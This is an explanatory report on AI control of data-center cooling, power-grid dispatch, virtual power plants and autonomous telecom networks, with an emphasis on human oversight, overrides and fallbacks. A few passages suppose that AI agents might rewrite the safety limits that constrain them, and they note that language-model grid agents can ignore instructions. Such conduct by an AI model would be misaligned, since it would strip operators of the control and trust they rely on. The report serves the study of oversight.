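Operators may sometimes have been wrong to intervene. In some cases the chilled water could be no warmer than 45 °F (7 °C), and the controller set a chiller to 47 °F. The water still reached the building at 45 °F, because the chiller's sensor read two degrees higher than the one on the main supply and the controller had learned to correct for the mismatch. An operator who saw only the chiller setting could easily have overridden a good decision, which is one reason a high override rate would not prove that oversight was working well.

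The third trial took place in a commercial data center in China, in two rooms that serve a large video-sharing website. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller entirely on past records and ran it there for more than 2,000 hours during 2024. It sent commands directly to the fans and valves every five minutes. The data center's operator first let it control four cooling units in each room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. The cold aisles stayed below their 25 °C limit throughout.

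The main energy results for full control cover 24 hours in one room and 55 in the other, much less than 2,000 hours. Across all stages, the ratio of the cooling units' energy use to the servers' fell by 14% to 21%. In the second room, the cooling units' power use fell from about 37 kW to 30 kW, while the servers used around 600 kW. These figures exclude the chillers. The controller slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly wider, which may have shifted some of the work to the chillers and made the overall saving smaller.

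Zhan and colleagues also built a test room with 22 servers, where they could try methods too risky for a working data center. Two other learning algorithms saved energy there but repeatedly let the cold aisle get too warm. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes one remedy, a controller that first learned by imitation, with a separate step that corrected its unsafe actions. This controller had far fewer temperature violations than controllers that relied on penalties during training. This result supports Google's decision to check actions outside the learned model.

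### Current deployments

In a pilot that began in 2021, Meta let a learned controller directly set how much air fans supplied to its data centers in one region. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports average savings of 20% in fan energy and 4% in water, and says Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centers. Meta (2022) had warned that experimenting on a live data center is risky because one miscalculation could cause a loss of power, so its engineers trained the controller in a simulator. The controller chooses only the airflow, and the building must still stay within fixed ranges of temperature and humidity. Meta's account does not describe who can override the controller or how often anyone has.

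Equinix, which rents data center space to other companies, uses learned controllers at several sites and was considering a wider rollout in May 2026. Benitez explains in *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* that a model makes small changes to the temperature and humidity of the air and learns from the results. A gateway checks each recommendation and rejects any that would take the building outside safe limits. No technician needs to approve the rest. The company credits the system with saving 900 MWh a year in Frankfurt and improving annual PUE by 10% at a site in Singapore.

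Benitez, a director of engineering at the company, also argues for automation by writing that "dashboards are dead" because workers don't have time to look at them. He is probably right about the workers, but a human on the loop is supposed to be watching. If technicians had no time for dashboards when they had to act on them, they seem unlikely to study them now that the software acts by itself. In that case, Equinix is protected mainly by the gateway and whatever alarms still reach a person.

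Other recent designs keep people more involved. Software from Penn State gives operators recommendations, and *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers* (Tkacik, 2026) reports a saving of over 24% in a simulated data center in Houston and a commercial deal with a real one in Pennsylvania. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing each action in a digital twin, a detailed simulation kept up to date with sensor data, before an expert approves it, changes it or chooses a more conservative strategy. However, the expert check is optional, and the conservative strategy is another learned controller. In tests on the digital twin, the paper's best controller saved 4.09% compared with a conventional one.

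In a survey of more than 600 data-center operators by the Uptime Institute, a firm that inspects and rates data centers, only one in three said they would trust AI to control equipment, and only 14% would trust it to change equipment configurations, IEEE Spectrum reports. Most would trust it to analyze sensor data or prioritize alarms, according to the Uptime Institute. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier Uptime survey in which the share of respondents confident in AI decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

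These surveys count operators rather than buildings or megawatts. Google and Meta run far more capacity than a typical respondent, so AI may control a larger share of the world's data center cooling than the survey results suggest, though nobody appears to publish that share.

### Why the savings are hard to compare

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always directly comparable and may be a poor guide to what other operators can expect. It notes that people still cite Google's 40% savings figure from 2016. The main results from live data centers are hard to compare because each covers a different part of the cooling system.

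| Source | Reported saving | What it counts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and Gao | 40% | All cooling energy at one site | Recommendations on and off |
| Lazic and colleagues | About 9% | Power and water costs of a server floor's cooling units | About a day against a week |
| Luo and colleagues | 9% and 13% | Energy of a whole chiller plant | Alternate days for three months |
| Zhan and colleagues | 14% to 21% | Energy of air-cooling units relative to servers | Periods with similar server loads |
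| Meta | 20% | Energy of supply fans | Apparently the old airflow settings |

Estimated savings can depend even more on the choice of method than on the choice of equipment. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) estimates how much energy better control could have saved at one facility in 2023. Its broadest calculation gives 126.8 MWh. Capping the estimate reduces it to 82.1 MWh, and counting only changes that passed a stricter review leaves 13.4 MWh, about a tenth of the first figure.

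The financial savings are modest too. That study values electricity at $60 per MWh, which would make Equinix's saving in Frankfurt worth $54,000 a year. Even at three times that price, a single $1 million outage would cancel about six years of savings, and Zhang and colleagues write that nearly 20% of high-impact outages cost more than $1 million. Operators therefore have good reason to keep the safety limits tight and the old control system working, whatever they think about AI.

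### How fast a hall overheats

In a data center, the time to harm depends mainly on how quickly the hall heats up. A rough estimate follows from dividing the heat that a hall can absorb by the rate at which its servers produce it:

time = heat capacity × temperature rise / server power

Suppose a hall has 50 racks that use 12 kW each, or 600 kW in total, about the same as the rooms in China. If the hall contains 2,000 cubic meters of air and 30 tonnes of servers and racks, warming the air by 1 °C takes about 2.4 megajoules, and warming the equipment by 1 °C takes about 15 megajoules. If all cooling stops and only the air absorbs the heat, the hall goes from 25 °C to 35 °C, a common upper limit for servers, in 40 seconds. If the equipment also absorbs its full share, this takes nearly five minutes. The real time should be in between, because metal warms more slowly than air.

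If cooling fails completely, a technician already at the controls might just have time to respond, but one who has to drive to the site would not. An AI controller with a five-minute cycle might also be too slow, because the hall could overheat between two of its decisions. Protection has to come from equipment that acts without input from either, such as standby cooling units and servers that shut themselves down when they get too hot.

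A bad setpoint usually leaves more time to respond. If the controller provides 10% too little cooling, the same hall takes about 48 minutes to warm by 10 °C, and in practice longer, because the cooling units remove more heat as the air gets warmer. That is enough time to diagnose the problem and switch back to conventional control, if somebody responds to the alarm. Limits on how far a setting can move in one step, like those on the Google server floor, help keep the warming slow when a controller makes a mistake.

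Operators can also give themselves more time to respond by storing chilled water. If the chillers fail but the fans and pumps keep running on backup power, a tank with 50 cubic meters of chilled water can absorb the heat of the 600 kW hall for about 45 minutes while warming by 8 °C.

Newer computing equipment shortens the time further. Nearly a quarter of operators in Uptime's 2026 survey have some racks that use more than 30 kW, and a few have racks above 100 kW, according to Techstrong IT's *Survey Enterprise IT Shifts Off Premises as AI Reshapes Data Centers*. If every rack in the example used 30 kW and weighed the same as before, even the longer estimate would fall from five minutes to two. The densest racks generally need liquid cooling, and *LC-Opt* (2025) tests learned controllers for it, including control of the valves that supply groups of servers.

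### What it costs to leave AI mode

A data center that turns off AI control of its cooling normally returns to conventional software and pays somewhat more for electricity, a milder consequence than a country would face if it disconnected an AI grid dispatcher it had come to depend on.

The trials incidentally tested this fallback. Luo and colleagues alternated controllers each day for three months, returning each plant to conventional control dozens of times. In China, two weeks of conventional control followed two weeks under the learned controller. But once a company adopts a learned controller permanently, it no longer needs such comparisons, and the conventional software may go unused for months while the equipment around it changes.

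In a new building, the conventional fallback might never be ready. Lazic and colleagues write that setting up cooling control for a new server floor typically takes weeks with existing techniques, while their controller needed a few hours. Meta plans to apply its method to future data centers from the design phase. It hasn't announced that it will skip the conventional setup, but an operator in a hurry might. Leaving AI mode would then mean relying on rules that nobody had properly tuned.

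Operators publish much less about whether people could run the cooling if both kinds of software failed. The accounts from Google, Meta and Equinix describe energy savings and safety limits, but they don't include override counts or results from drills in which staff ran the plant by hand. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) says concerns about AI's effect on staff performance are valid, and reports that only 40% of operators now expect AI to reduce human error, down 11 percentage points in a year. A timed drill would be better evidence than these opinions.

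### AI that cools its own servers

Some of these halls contain the computers on which AI systems run, so AI now helps to operate buildings that AI needs. This is weak evidence that AI is becoming self-sufficient, because the AI that controls the cooling is largely unrelated to the AI that runs on the computers. The controller that Luo and colleagues built consists of ten small neural networks that use sensor data to predict energy use and readings such as temperatures. It is not a language model and cannot negotiate with anyone.

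While the interlocks and the conventional fallback work, control over a data center's cooling gives an AI system very little leverage or authority over the building's owners. The system has little discretion, and an operator can replace it with conventional controls that use some extra electricity. If it somehow let the hall overheat, it would shut down the servers that other AI systems were using.

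This could change if AI systems could alter the limits themselves. So far people have made those changes, as when Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax constraints. Equinix hopes to move on to AI agents that communicate with those of its vendors and suppliers. An agent that could rewrite the gateway's rules, or have a supplier do so, would have far more authority than one that adjusts the airflow, even if both normally produced the same temperatures.

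## Power-grid dispatch under AI control

A controller that mismanages a data center's cooling can shut down one building, but dispatch affects everyone on the grid because a grid stores very little energy and supply must match demand at every moment. Conventional software already did most of this matching before control rooms used neural networks, so the effect of AI depends on which decisions people were still making.

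### Who decided what before modern AI

Protective relays make the fastest decisions. In November 2026 the power company in Wenzhou, in China's Zhejiang province, installed two switching cabinets at an industrial park with more than a hundred small firms. If a branch line short-circuits, a relay opens the switch to that branch within milliseconds, and the company's automation system restores power to the rest of the park within seconds. A local news report, 温州新闻网's *国网温州供电公司：“自愈”能力新升级 助力小微园供电可靠* (2026), calls the equipment smarter and "self-healing", but none of the functions it describes requires machine learning.

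Frequency control works over seconds. When a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down as they give up some of their rotational energy, and the grid's frequency falls at a rate of roughly

rate = f × P / (2 × H × S)

where f is the normal frequency, P is the lost power, and S is the combined rating of the generators still spinning. H is their inertia constant, the number of seconds for which their stored energy could supply their full rating. Suppose a 50 Hz grid has 60 GW of generators with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, and it loses 2 GW. The frequency falls by about 0.2 Hz every second. If nothing responded, it would reach 49 Hz in less than five seconds, and at about that point many grids automatically disconnect customers to save the rest of the system. No dispatcher could diagnose the problem in that time. Governors on the generators therefore raise output by themselves,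 and a central program called automatic generation control sends further corrections to selected plants every few seconds.

About every five minutes, another program works out the cheapest way to meet demand, a calculation engineers call economic dispatch. Suppose demand is 900 MW and three power stations offer 500 MW at $20 per MWh, 300 MW at $35, and 400 MW at $60. The program uses the two cheaper stations in full and takes 100 MW from the third, for a total of $26,500 an hour. If the line from the cheapest station can carry only 400 MW, the program takes another 100 MW from the most expensive station, and the total rises to $30,500 an hour. A real grid has far more stations and lines, but an engineer who doubts a result can still rerun the calculation.

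Operators watch these results and can intervene, but they don't approve each one. Their supervision of the inputs can also be weak. ERCOT runs the grid that serves about 90% of Texas's electricity demand. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), wrong input data for the dispatch calculation caused most of the price anomalies in its real-time market, and some problems could go undetected for over six months. No learned controller was involved, so the human oversight that AI might erode was already patchy in places.

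Day-ahead scheduling leaves much more time for review. Large power stations can take hours to start, so operators decide a day ahead which ones to run. On the Wu River in southwest China, where one company has 8.7 GW of hydropower, an AI model forecasts wind, sunshine and river flow up to 15 days ahead. Staff use the forecasts to prepare the next day's generation plan, which appears on screen after a mouse click, according to 新华网's *依靠AI大模型 乌江流域的“水风光”被精确“读懂”* (2026), a state-media report.

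People kept the decisions that don't fit a routine calculation. Dispatchers open and close lines, release equipment for repair, order power stations to stop, and work out how to restore supply after a fault. They usually have minutes or hours to make these decisions.

| Timescale | Decision | Human review before modern AI | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | A relay isolates a fault | None, though engineers choose the settings | Proposed relay settings |
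| Seconds | Generators correct the frequency | None for individual signals | Learned emergency control |
| About five minutes | Economic dispatch | Operators watch and can intervene | Better forecasts, faster approximate solutions |
| Minutes to hours | Switching lines, stopping units, handling faults | A dispatcher decides and gives the order | Draft plans, or agents that give the order |
| A day ahead | Which power stations will run | Staff check the schedule | Forecasts and draft schedules |

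Learned software can influence the automatic loops without issuing commands. If it forecasts demand badly, the dispatch program will set generator output for the wrong level of demand, even when the program itself works correctly. An agent that opens lines or stops generators is a bigger change because it takes over decisions that people used to make one at a time.

### The agent in Xinchang

The clearest report of AI doing a dispatcher's job comes from Xinchang, a county in Zhejiang where the state-owned utility State Grid is testing an AI agent. On a sunny day, solar panels on a local network can produce more electricity than nearby customers use. The surplus flows back into the higher-voltage grid, which can push voltages above their limits and cause protective equipment designed for one-way flow to malfunction.

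On June 12, 2026, as temperatures and solar output rose, the agent issued commands to stop hydropower units and changed the operating mode of two 35 kV lines and three 10 kV lines. This eliminated the reverse flow, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026). These actions make sense. Stopping hydropower leaves room for solar, and dams can often store water for later use, though sunlight can't be stored that way. Reconfiguring lines can connect areas with surplus power to areas that need it. But State Grid created the agent using reinforcement learning, so its choice of units and lines came at least partly from training.

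Xinhua Silk Road, a service of China's state news agency, does not report whether a dispatcher approved the commands, how many units stopped, what limits applied to the agent, or whether dispatchers had rejected any of its earlier decisions. The wording suggests a closed loop, but it would fit almost as well if a dispatcher had approved the plan with a click. State Grid does not appear to have published a technical paper on the pilot, and there seems to be no second public account of the event in Chinese or English.

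Xinhua's coverage of another project suggests that the Xinchang report, which is in English, may overstate the agent's independence. In July 2026 a hydropower company launched an AI model for a group of dams, wind farms and solar plants on the Yalong River in Sichuan. Xinhua's *China unveils first AI operation model for large-scale clean energy base* (2026), citing the developer, reported in English that the model "adjusts reservoir operations in real time". In the agency's Chinese report of the same day, 新华社's *给千万千瓦级清洁能源基地配上AI“指挥官”* (2026), the model's technical lead, Zhou Yu, explains that the model does the fast calculation and professionals make the final decisions. Someone who read only the English report would probably conclude that the model acts by itself.

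The published results of the pilot don't settle the matter either. Solar forecasts in the area were 97.2% accurate, and the rate at which the area used its renewable electricity rose about 32% from a year earlier. Neither figure measures how well the agent chose its actions, and the second could also reflect weather, new equipment or changes in demand.

Researchers are more cautious about reinforcement learning. *基于生成式多对抗强化学习的高比例新能源电网日内优化调度* (Yang, Song and colleagues), a paper on intraday scheduling with State Grid co-authors, describes the method as still limited in handling uncertainty about how the grid's state will change. *基于深度强化学习的新型配电系统优化运行研究综述* (王, 高 and colleagues, 2025) reviews the method's use in local distribution networks like Xinchang's and lists high uncertainty, interactions that are hard to model, and the difficulty of solving large systems as key challenges. A pilot can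 still succeed, especially on a small network with few possible actions, but success in one county is weak evidence that the method would work on a provincial grid.

If the agent did act alone, this is the best available example of AI taking over a decision that dispatchers used to make. The immediate stakes were modest, since lines at 10 and 35 kV supply neighborhoods and towns, and a mistake would probably have cut off part of a county rather than a region. Dispatchers did this work until recently, so they can presumably still do it. State Grid plans to expand the system's use in the province, which could weaken that ability over time.

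### Chinese dispatchers with AI assistants

Elsewhere in Zhejiang, dispatchers still give the orders, according to State Grid subsidiaries. In Jiaxing, an assistant called Qihang detects anomalies, makes automated voice calls, drafts the tickets that authorize switching, and sends work orders to crews. China Daily reports that a dispatcher used it to handle a tripped line on the morning Typhoon Co-may hit the province in July 2025. A trial in the city of Pinghu cut the time spent looking up information by 30% and made the handling of critical operations over 40% more efficient, according to a company dispatcher. Qihang can call people and send them to jobs, but the report doesn't describe it operating the grid's equipment.

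The assistant in Hangzhou, called Guangqing, comes closer to making the decision. *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员* (张, 张 and 张, 2026) describes how the control room used it on August 6, the city's 24th very hot day of the summer, when a 220 kV substation was at risk of overloading. Mo Yajun, who leads a dispatch team, typed in the problem, and Guangqing produced a map of the load and a plan to supply some customers by another route. Mo said his team issues orders based on its plans, which takes at least half an hour less than working out a plan by hand.

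Saving half an hour is useful in a heat wave, but it means the dispatchers have stopped doing half an hour of analysis. They can't be deriving each plan independently, or they would save no time, so they are presumably checking it for errors they can recognize. How much protection this gives depends on how often the plans are wrong in ways that are hard to spot, and on whether the team could still devise a good plan without the software. The company reports that dispatch has become more than three times as efficient, but it doesn't report the override rate, which is how often dispatchers change or reject a plan.

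The same question applies to the Yalong model, on a longer timescale. The model produces several generation plans within minutes and extends useful forecasts of river flow from about ten days to 60. An official at the company's control center told Xinhua (*China Focus*, 2026) that analyzing inflows and planning operations used to take one to two hours and now takes about ten minutes. Dams usually respond slowly enough that staff could spend another hour checking a plan without harm, but whether they do depends on staffing and habit.

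People in the industry expect humans to keep making the decisions, with AI assisting, for a considerable time, according to *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用* (2026), a report in the state-run economic newspaper 经济参考报. In it, the climatologist Chen Deliang argues that dispatch software should explain why it recommends a plan, what the risks are and which factors were decisive. An explanation would make a ten-minute review more useful, provided it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

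### North American control rooms

NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, discussed AI in real-time operations in a white paper in November 2024. In May 2026 it took more forceful action on a different problem, the electricity that computers use. NERC had observed large computing customers suddenly reducing their demand, and power swings that developed within seconds and left little or no time to respond. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) explains that NERC issued an alert ordering grid companies to take seven actions and report back by August 3. Data centers that run AI can disturb a grid without helping to dispatch it. The alert doesn't cover how much authority operators should give AI in a control room.

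In August 2025 ERCOT was using machine learning mainly for forecasting. Its tools predict how much energy Texas's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will use, from two hours to a week ahead. It was also developing a tool to find unnoticed pricing errors. None of these tools gives commands to power stations. The same paper lists other possible uses, including using machine learning to calculate safe power flows faster and having language models suggest actions in an emergency, such as cutting off some customers.

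ERCOT attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what learned models do. Other obstacles are that much of its data is incomplete or hard to access, few of its staff have experience with machine learning, and security standards limit its use of cloud computing. None of these obstacles comes from a decision to keep people in control, so engineers could remove them all without anyone deciding whether people should stay in control.

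The most advanced of the North American assistants is at CAISO, which runs most of California's grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. The assistant helps staff review "outages", which here usually means equipment that a company wants to take out of service, not blackouts. Approving two repairs that are safe separately but dangerous together could overload the grid.

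CAISO began testing the assistant, called Genie, in 2025. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes four agents that operators tested one by one. One agent looks for important words in the requests and flags discrepancies, a second finds similar past cases, and a third writes a nightly summary. CAISO's Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that Genie would only advise operators, who would still make the final decisions.

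Genie has since gone into daily use, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026). Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which sells Genie, so his account is probably favorable. He reports that CAISO receives more than 700 new requests a day, which take staff about 40 hours to review, or about three and a half minutes each. Before the reviewers start work, Genie analyzes over 500 of the next day's requests in less than eight minutes, or about one per second. The reviewers see its evidence and make the final decision.

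Genie is advisory, but it can affect the outcome by influencing which requests people examine closely. Flagging a harmless request wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while missing a dangerous one may lead the reviewer to give it less attention than before. Khuhro describes human reviewers as a second line of defense against such misses, which is true only if they keep examining requests that Genie has not flagged. CAISO could test this by inserting known errors into a sample of unflagged requests and counting how many the reviewers catch.

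The other assistants are further from the equipment, because an operator still has to act on what they suggest. At a March 2026 webinar, EPRI (2026), a research institute that works with the power industry, demonstrated aLLarMa, which answers plain-English questions about alarms and now suggests basic actions. A large disturbance can set off 1,000 alarms in an hour, according to *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) from NLR, a US national laboratory. NLR is building eGridGPT to help operators interpret such data and to recommend what to do.

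A less obvious way for AI to gain influence over the grid is through engineering studies, which EPRI's planning assistant, Raphson, runs with teams of agents. Its protection agent checks whether relays will work together correctly, and its listed tasks include updating their settings. An engineer approves the scope of the work and reviews the results, and the updates presumably apply to a simulated grid first. But relays act on their settings within milliseconds. If engineers came to accept the agent's settings without understanding them, AI would have shaped the grid's fastest responses, even though the relays still followed fixed rules.

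Researchers have also worked on direct control. A report by PNNL, another national laboratory, refers to HADREC, a system that applies reinforcement learning to real-time emergency control. The case for leaving people out is strongest in emergencies, since harm may occur within a few seconds. But emergencies are rare, so a learned controller would have few real examples to train on, and its owners would have few chances to see it fail safely. PNNL's more recent work uses language models. Khuhro reports that its agents call conventional power-flow programs and rerun safety checks on any action they recommend, because language models can ignore instructions or invent data types that don't exist.

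The assistants at CAISO, EPRI and NLR and ERCOT's two tools do not appear to operate grid equipment. That is good evidence about these prominent projects but weaker evidence about the continent's thousands of smaller utilities, which publish much less. Utility Dive reports industry concern that algorithms could bypass human decisions and cause the failures they were supposed to prevent.

### Batteries and virtual power plants

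Software outside the control room probably makes far more unreviewed decisions than an AI dispatcher, though it gets less attention. A large battery earns money by charging when electricity is cheap and selling when it is expensive. In a market with five-minute dispatch, a program forecasts prices and submits bids, the grid operator's dispatch software accepts some of them, and the battery charges or discharges accordingly. The program then checks how much energy is left and bids again. People set limits on risk and battery wear, but nobody has to approve each bid. Tesla's Autobidder, for example, has run the Hornsdale battery in South Australia.

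These bids involve real discretion. Suppose a 100 MW battery is full at 5 p.m. and can sell its energy for $90 per MWh. The program expects the price at 7 p.m. to be either $300, if the grid is short of power, or $50, if it isn't. Waiting pays on average when

300p + 50(1 − p) > 90

where p is the probability of a shortage. This is true whenever p exceeds 16%. A learned forecast that moves from 15% to 17% therefore takes 100 MW off the market for two hours. If the shortage comes, the grid benefits from the wait. If the grid needed the power at 5 p.m., the program has made matters worse without breaking any rule. The market operator may be able to order the battery to discharge, but its staff first have to notice that they need to.

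A single battery has little effect on a large grid, but many batteries running the same software might have a large one, because they could all make the same mistake at once. In the earlier example of a 60 GW grid, suppose one vendor's program controls 3 GW of batteries and a fault switches them all from full discharge to full charge. The grid loses 6 GW, three times as much as when the power station failed, and its frequency would fall to 49 Hz in less than two seconds if nothing responded. This could happen even if the vendor had only a tiny share of the electricity business. A simple interlock that limited how fast each battery could change its output would prevent it.

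A virtual power plant extends the same idea to equipment owned by many customers. It combines batteries, car chargers, air conditioners and factory machines so that a grid company can treat them as one power station. China's virtual power plants could adjust up to 20.4 GW at the end of June 2026, according to government figures reported by Xinhua. This is about 1.3% of the record national demand of 1,551 GW that 经济参考报 reported for July 14.

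Comparable figures from other countries are hard to find because definitions differ. In 2023 the US Department of Energy estimated that American virtual power plants had between 30 and 60 GW of capacity, much of it in older programs that pay customers to reduce demand when supplies are tight. The wide range suggests that people use the term loosely. The estimate is not evidence that AI controls more flexible demand in the United States than in China.

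Connected capacity is also a poor measure of how much AI decides. In August 2026 State Grid Changzhou Power Supply Company (2026) described a drill with 17 virtual power plants in a city in eastern China. The company's platform simulated the grid and automatically planned which areas should reduce demand. Each virtual power plant's operator then divided the task among its customers, who discharged their batteries or adjusted their equipment. The declared adjustable capacity was 164.4 MW, and the response peaked at 214.8 MW, 31% more. The company doesn't describe a learned controller, and customers seem to have made many of the adjustments themselves. A count of virtual power plant capacity would include all of this, even though AI may not have decided how any of it was used.

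AI has more freedom at a charging station in Chengdu. It schedules when electric cars connected to a virtual power plant charge and when they feed electricity back to the grid, within the owners' limits on range and battery level. Suppose a car has a 60 kWh battery that is 80% full, and its owner wants to keep at least 50%. The software can draw 18 kWh, which would last about two and a half hours on a 7 kW charger. The charger may count as 7 kW of adjustable capacity all day, but the software can use only those 18 kWh, and only until the owner drives away.

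Capacity should therefore count as under AI discretion only if learned software chooses the action, the command reaches the equipment directly, and nobody approves it first. A useful figure would also include how long the software could sustain the action and how many devices a single vendor can command. Neither China's 20.4 GW nor the American estimate separates capacity this way, so the share under AI discretion cannot be determined from either figure.

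Companies can also set up the direct connection before they introduce AI. On August 24, Hangzhou's power company tested remote control of equipment in an industrial park's microgrid, a small local network with its own solar panels and batteries, and used it to correct an excessive voltage. Sxcoal's *Zhejiang microgrid joins grid dispatch in 1st three-tier coordination* calls this a simulation test and doesn't attribute the decision to AI. Once such a connection exists, a company can replace the human dispatcher with an AI agent by changing its own software.

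Unlike a control room, a virtual power plant has no manual fallback if its software fails, because no crew can take over thousands of cars by hand. The result depends on what each charger does without instructions. If they all start charging as soon as their owners get home, the failure adds to the evening peak. If each one has a timer that waits until midnight, with a random delay so that they don't all start together, the failure may barely affect the grid.

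## Telecommunications networks that run themselves

Like a virtual power plant, a mobile network consists of thousands of scattered devices that no crew could run by hand. But engineers have long supervised these networks from control rooms called network operations centers, and software is now taking over much of that work. Telecom companies have a common scale for how much of the work the software does, while power companies appear to have no such scale.

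### From alarm to repair

Staff in an operations center watch for alarms, work out what caused them, and change the equipment's configuration or send a technician. If a digger cuts the fiber to a cell tower, the equipment at each end of the fiber raises an alarm, and nearby towers report congestion as phones switch to them. An engineer has to recognize that all these alarms have one cause and find the break. She may also adjust the nearby antennas to cover the gap until a crew repairs the fiber.

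The number of alarms makes this hard to do by hand. The Indonesian operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison processes 126,000 anomalies a month, or one every 21 seconds, according to TM Forum's *From ideas to impact* (2026), an awards announcement from an industry association of operators and their suppliers. Handling each one for ten minutes would take about 130 full-time engineers. Indosat's software resolves over 80% of faults by itself, and its diagnoses are more than 90% accurate. That could still leave up to 12,600 wrong diagnoses a month, though most are presumably minor.

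Operators first dealt with the volume of alarms by writing fixed rules. Globe, in the Philippines, ignores alarms that clear within five minutes, and opens a single repair ticket for an alarm that keeps switching on and off. Its software also uses a map of the network to separate the original fault from the alarms it causes. Even so, Globe counted 63,054 faults in its radio network from January to October 2025, about 207 a day, according to TM Forum's *ANLAV Report* (2025). External power failures accounted for 68% of them.

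### TM Forum's six levels

TM Forum began working on a definition of an autonomous network in 2019. Its scale runs from Level 0, where people do all dynamic tasks by hand, to Level 5, where the network runs without people. The scale covers five functions: detecting what is happening, analysing the cause, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision, and setting the goal, or "intent". An intent might limit the minutes of outage at each site without specifying how to meet that limit.

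3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, a standard from the body that writes the specifications for mobile networks, assigns the functions as follows:

| Level | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Execution | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Both | People | People | Both | People |
| 2 | Both | Both | People | System | People |
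| 3 | System | Both | Both | System | People |
| 4 | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5 | System | System | System | System | System |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for human control. People still take part in analysis and decisions at Level 3, but at Level 4 they only help to set the goals. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) describes this step as a shift from automation that people define to autonomous decision-making.

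According to a note in the 3GPP standard, a decision that a person has reviewed overrides the system's decision at every level. This gives people authority over the system, but they can use it only if someone reviews decisions, which Level 4 does not require.

Level 4 also applies only to "select scenarios" (Telecoms Tech News, 2026), while Level 5 applies to all scenarios. A scenario is one kind of work in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio equipment that connects phones. An operator can therefore have Level 4 fault management in its radio network while its engineers still plan upgrades by hand.

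### Weather interference in Australia

In June 2026 NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, became the first company in the country to earn a Level 4 validation. The validation applies to one job on the company's Fixed Wireless network, which links homes and businesses to nearby towers by radio and covers about 800,000 premises, many in regional areas.

The job is to manage atmospheric ducting, a weather condition in which layers of air bend radio signals and can carry them much farther than usual. Signals from a distant tower may then interfere with local ones and slow customers' connections. Mitchell (2026), in *NBN Co wins TM Forum Level 4 for service assurance*, notes that this interference can appear quickly and affect a large area, so it is difficult for people to manage alone.

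Ericsson (2026), the equipment maker that supplied the system, says its AI agent starts with a goal for the quality of service and turns it into specific tasks. The agent monitors the network, predicts when performance will get worse, and estimates the effect on customers. It then looks for the cause across different parts of the network, since a broken component or an overloaded link could slow connections. After that, it generates possible fixes, evaluates them and carries one out. If the fix doesn't work, the agent can reverse it or switch to a fallback. No person has to act in what Ericsson calls the "standard operational flow".

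Ericsson doesn't specify which settings the agent changes. Reducing a distant tower's transmission power is one plausible fix, but it could also weaken the signal for that tower's customers. If the agent makes such choices, it has some discretion over who gets good service. The stakes are fairly low, because a mistake would usually mean slow internet for a while.

Automatic rollback makes mistakes less harmful, but it isn't a human override. The agent must detect that its fix has failed, which it could miss if its measurements are wrong or it is tracking the wrong thing. An engineer might notice the failure from customers' complaints. Ericsson doesn't report how often the agent has acted, how often it has reversed a fix, or whether an engineer has ever had to step in.

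### Outside the standard flow

Ericsson also doesn't define the standard flow. Telecoms Tech News recommends asking any operator that makes such a claim what counts as non-standard, how often it happens and who is on duty when it does. At NBN Co, the exceptions probably include interference that the agent can't explain, fixes that exceed its permissions, and problems that persist after a rollback. They must also include repairs that require climbing a tower.

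A Malaysian case gives a better idea of how much work might remain for people. Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* reports that Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB), which runs a national 5G network, earned Level 4 for three of five categories of radio faults. DNB says these categories account for 98% of its incidents. On a network with as many faults as Globe's, the other 2% would come to about four a day, which may be too few for a large team to keep up its skills.

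The remaining faults may also be disproportionately serious. DNB's validation covers equipment, communications and environmental faults but, judging by the categories in Globe's assessment, leaves out processing errors and security. Attempts at unauthorized access made up only 1.6% of Globe's faults, but one successful intruder could do more damage than hundreds of local power cuts.

Leaving unusual cases to people works on an ordinary day, but a disaster may produce far more of them than people can review. During a severe winter storm in January 2026, T-Mobile's network in the United States made about 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep customers connected, the company's technology chief said, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. Reviewing each adjustment for one minute would have taken about 500 hours.

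*AI Agents in Telecom*, by the research firm TeckNexus, looked at 50 operators and found that all of them still have a person review exceptions. At 54% of them, a person carries out every action that an AI agent recommends. At another 42%, agents finish routine work alone. The sample includes agents for customer service and office work as well as for networks, and TeckNexus sells the full data.

This is reasonable evidence that operators want people involved, but weaker evidence that the reviewers could catch a serious mistake. As with CAISO's outage assistant, they may never look closely at a case the software has classified as routine.

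### How many networks have reached Level 4

By June 2026 TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators, according to Telecoms Tech News, which takes them to be for Level 4. By November there were 53 at 20 operators, up from 15 at six a year earlier, and 87% of them were in Asia, according to TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026). TM Forum's (2025) total of 48 certificates for November 2025 includes Levels 2 and 3, so the lower figure for June 2026 doesn't necessarily mean a decline.

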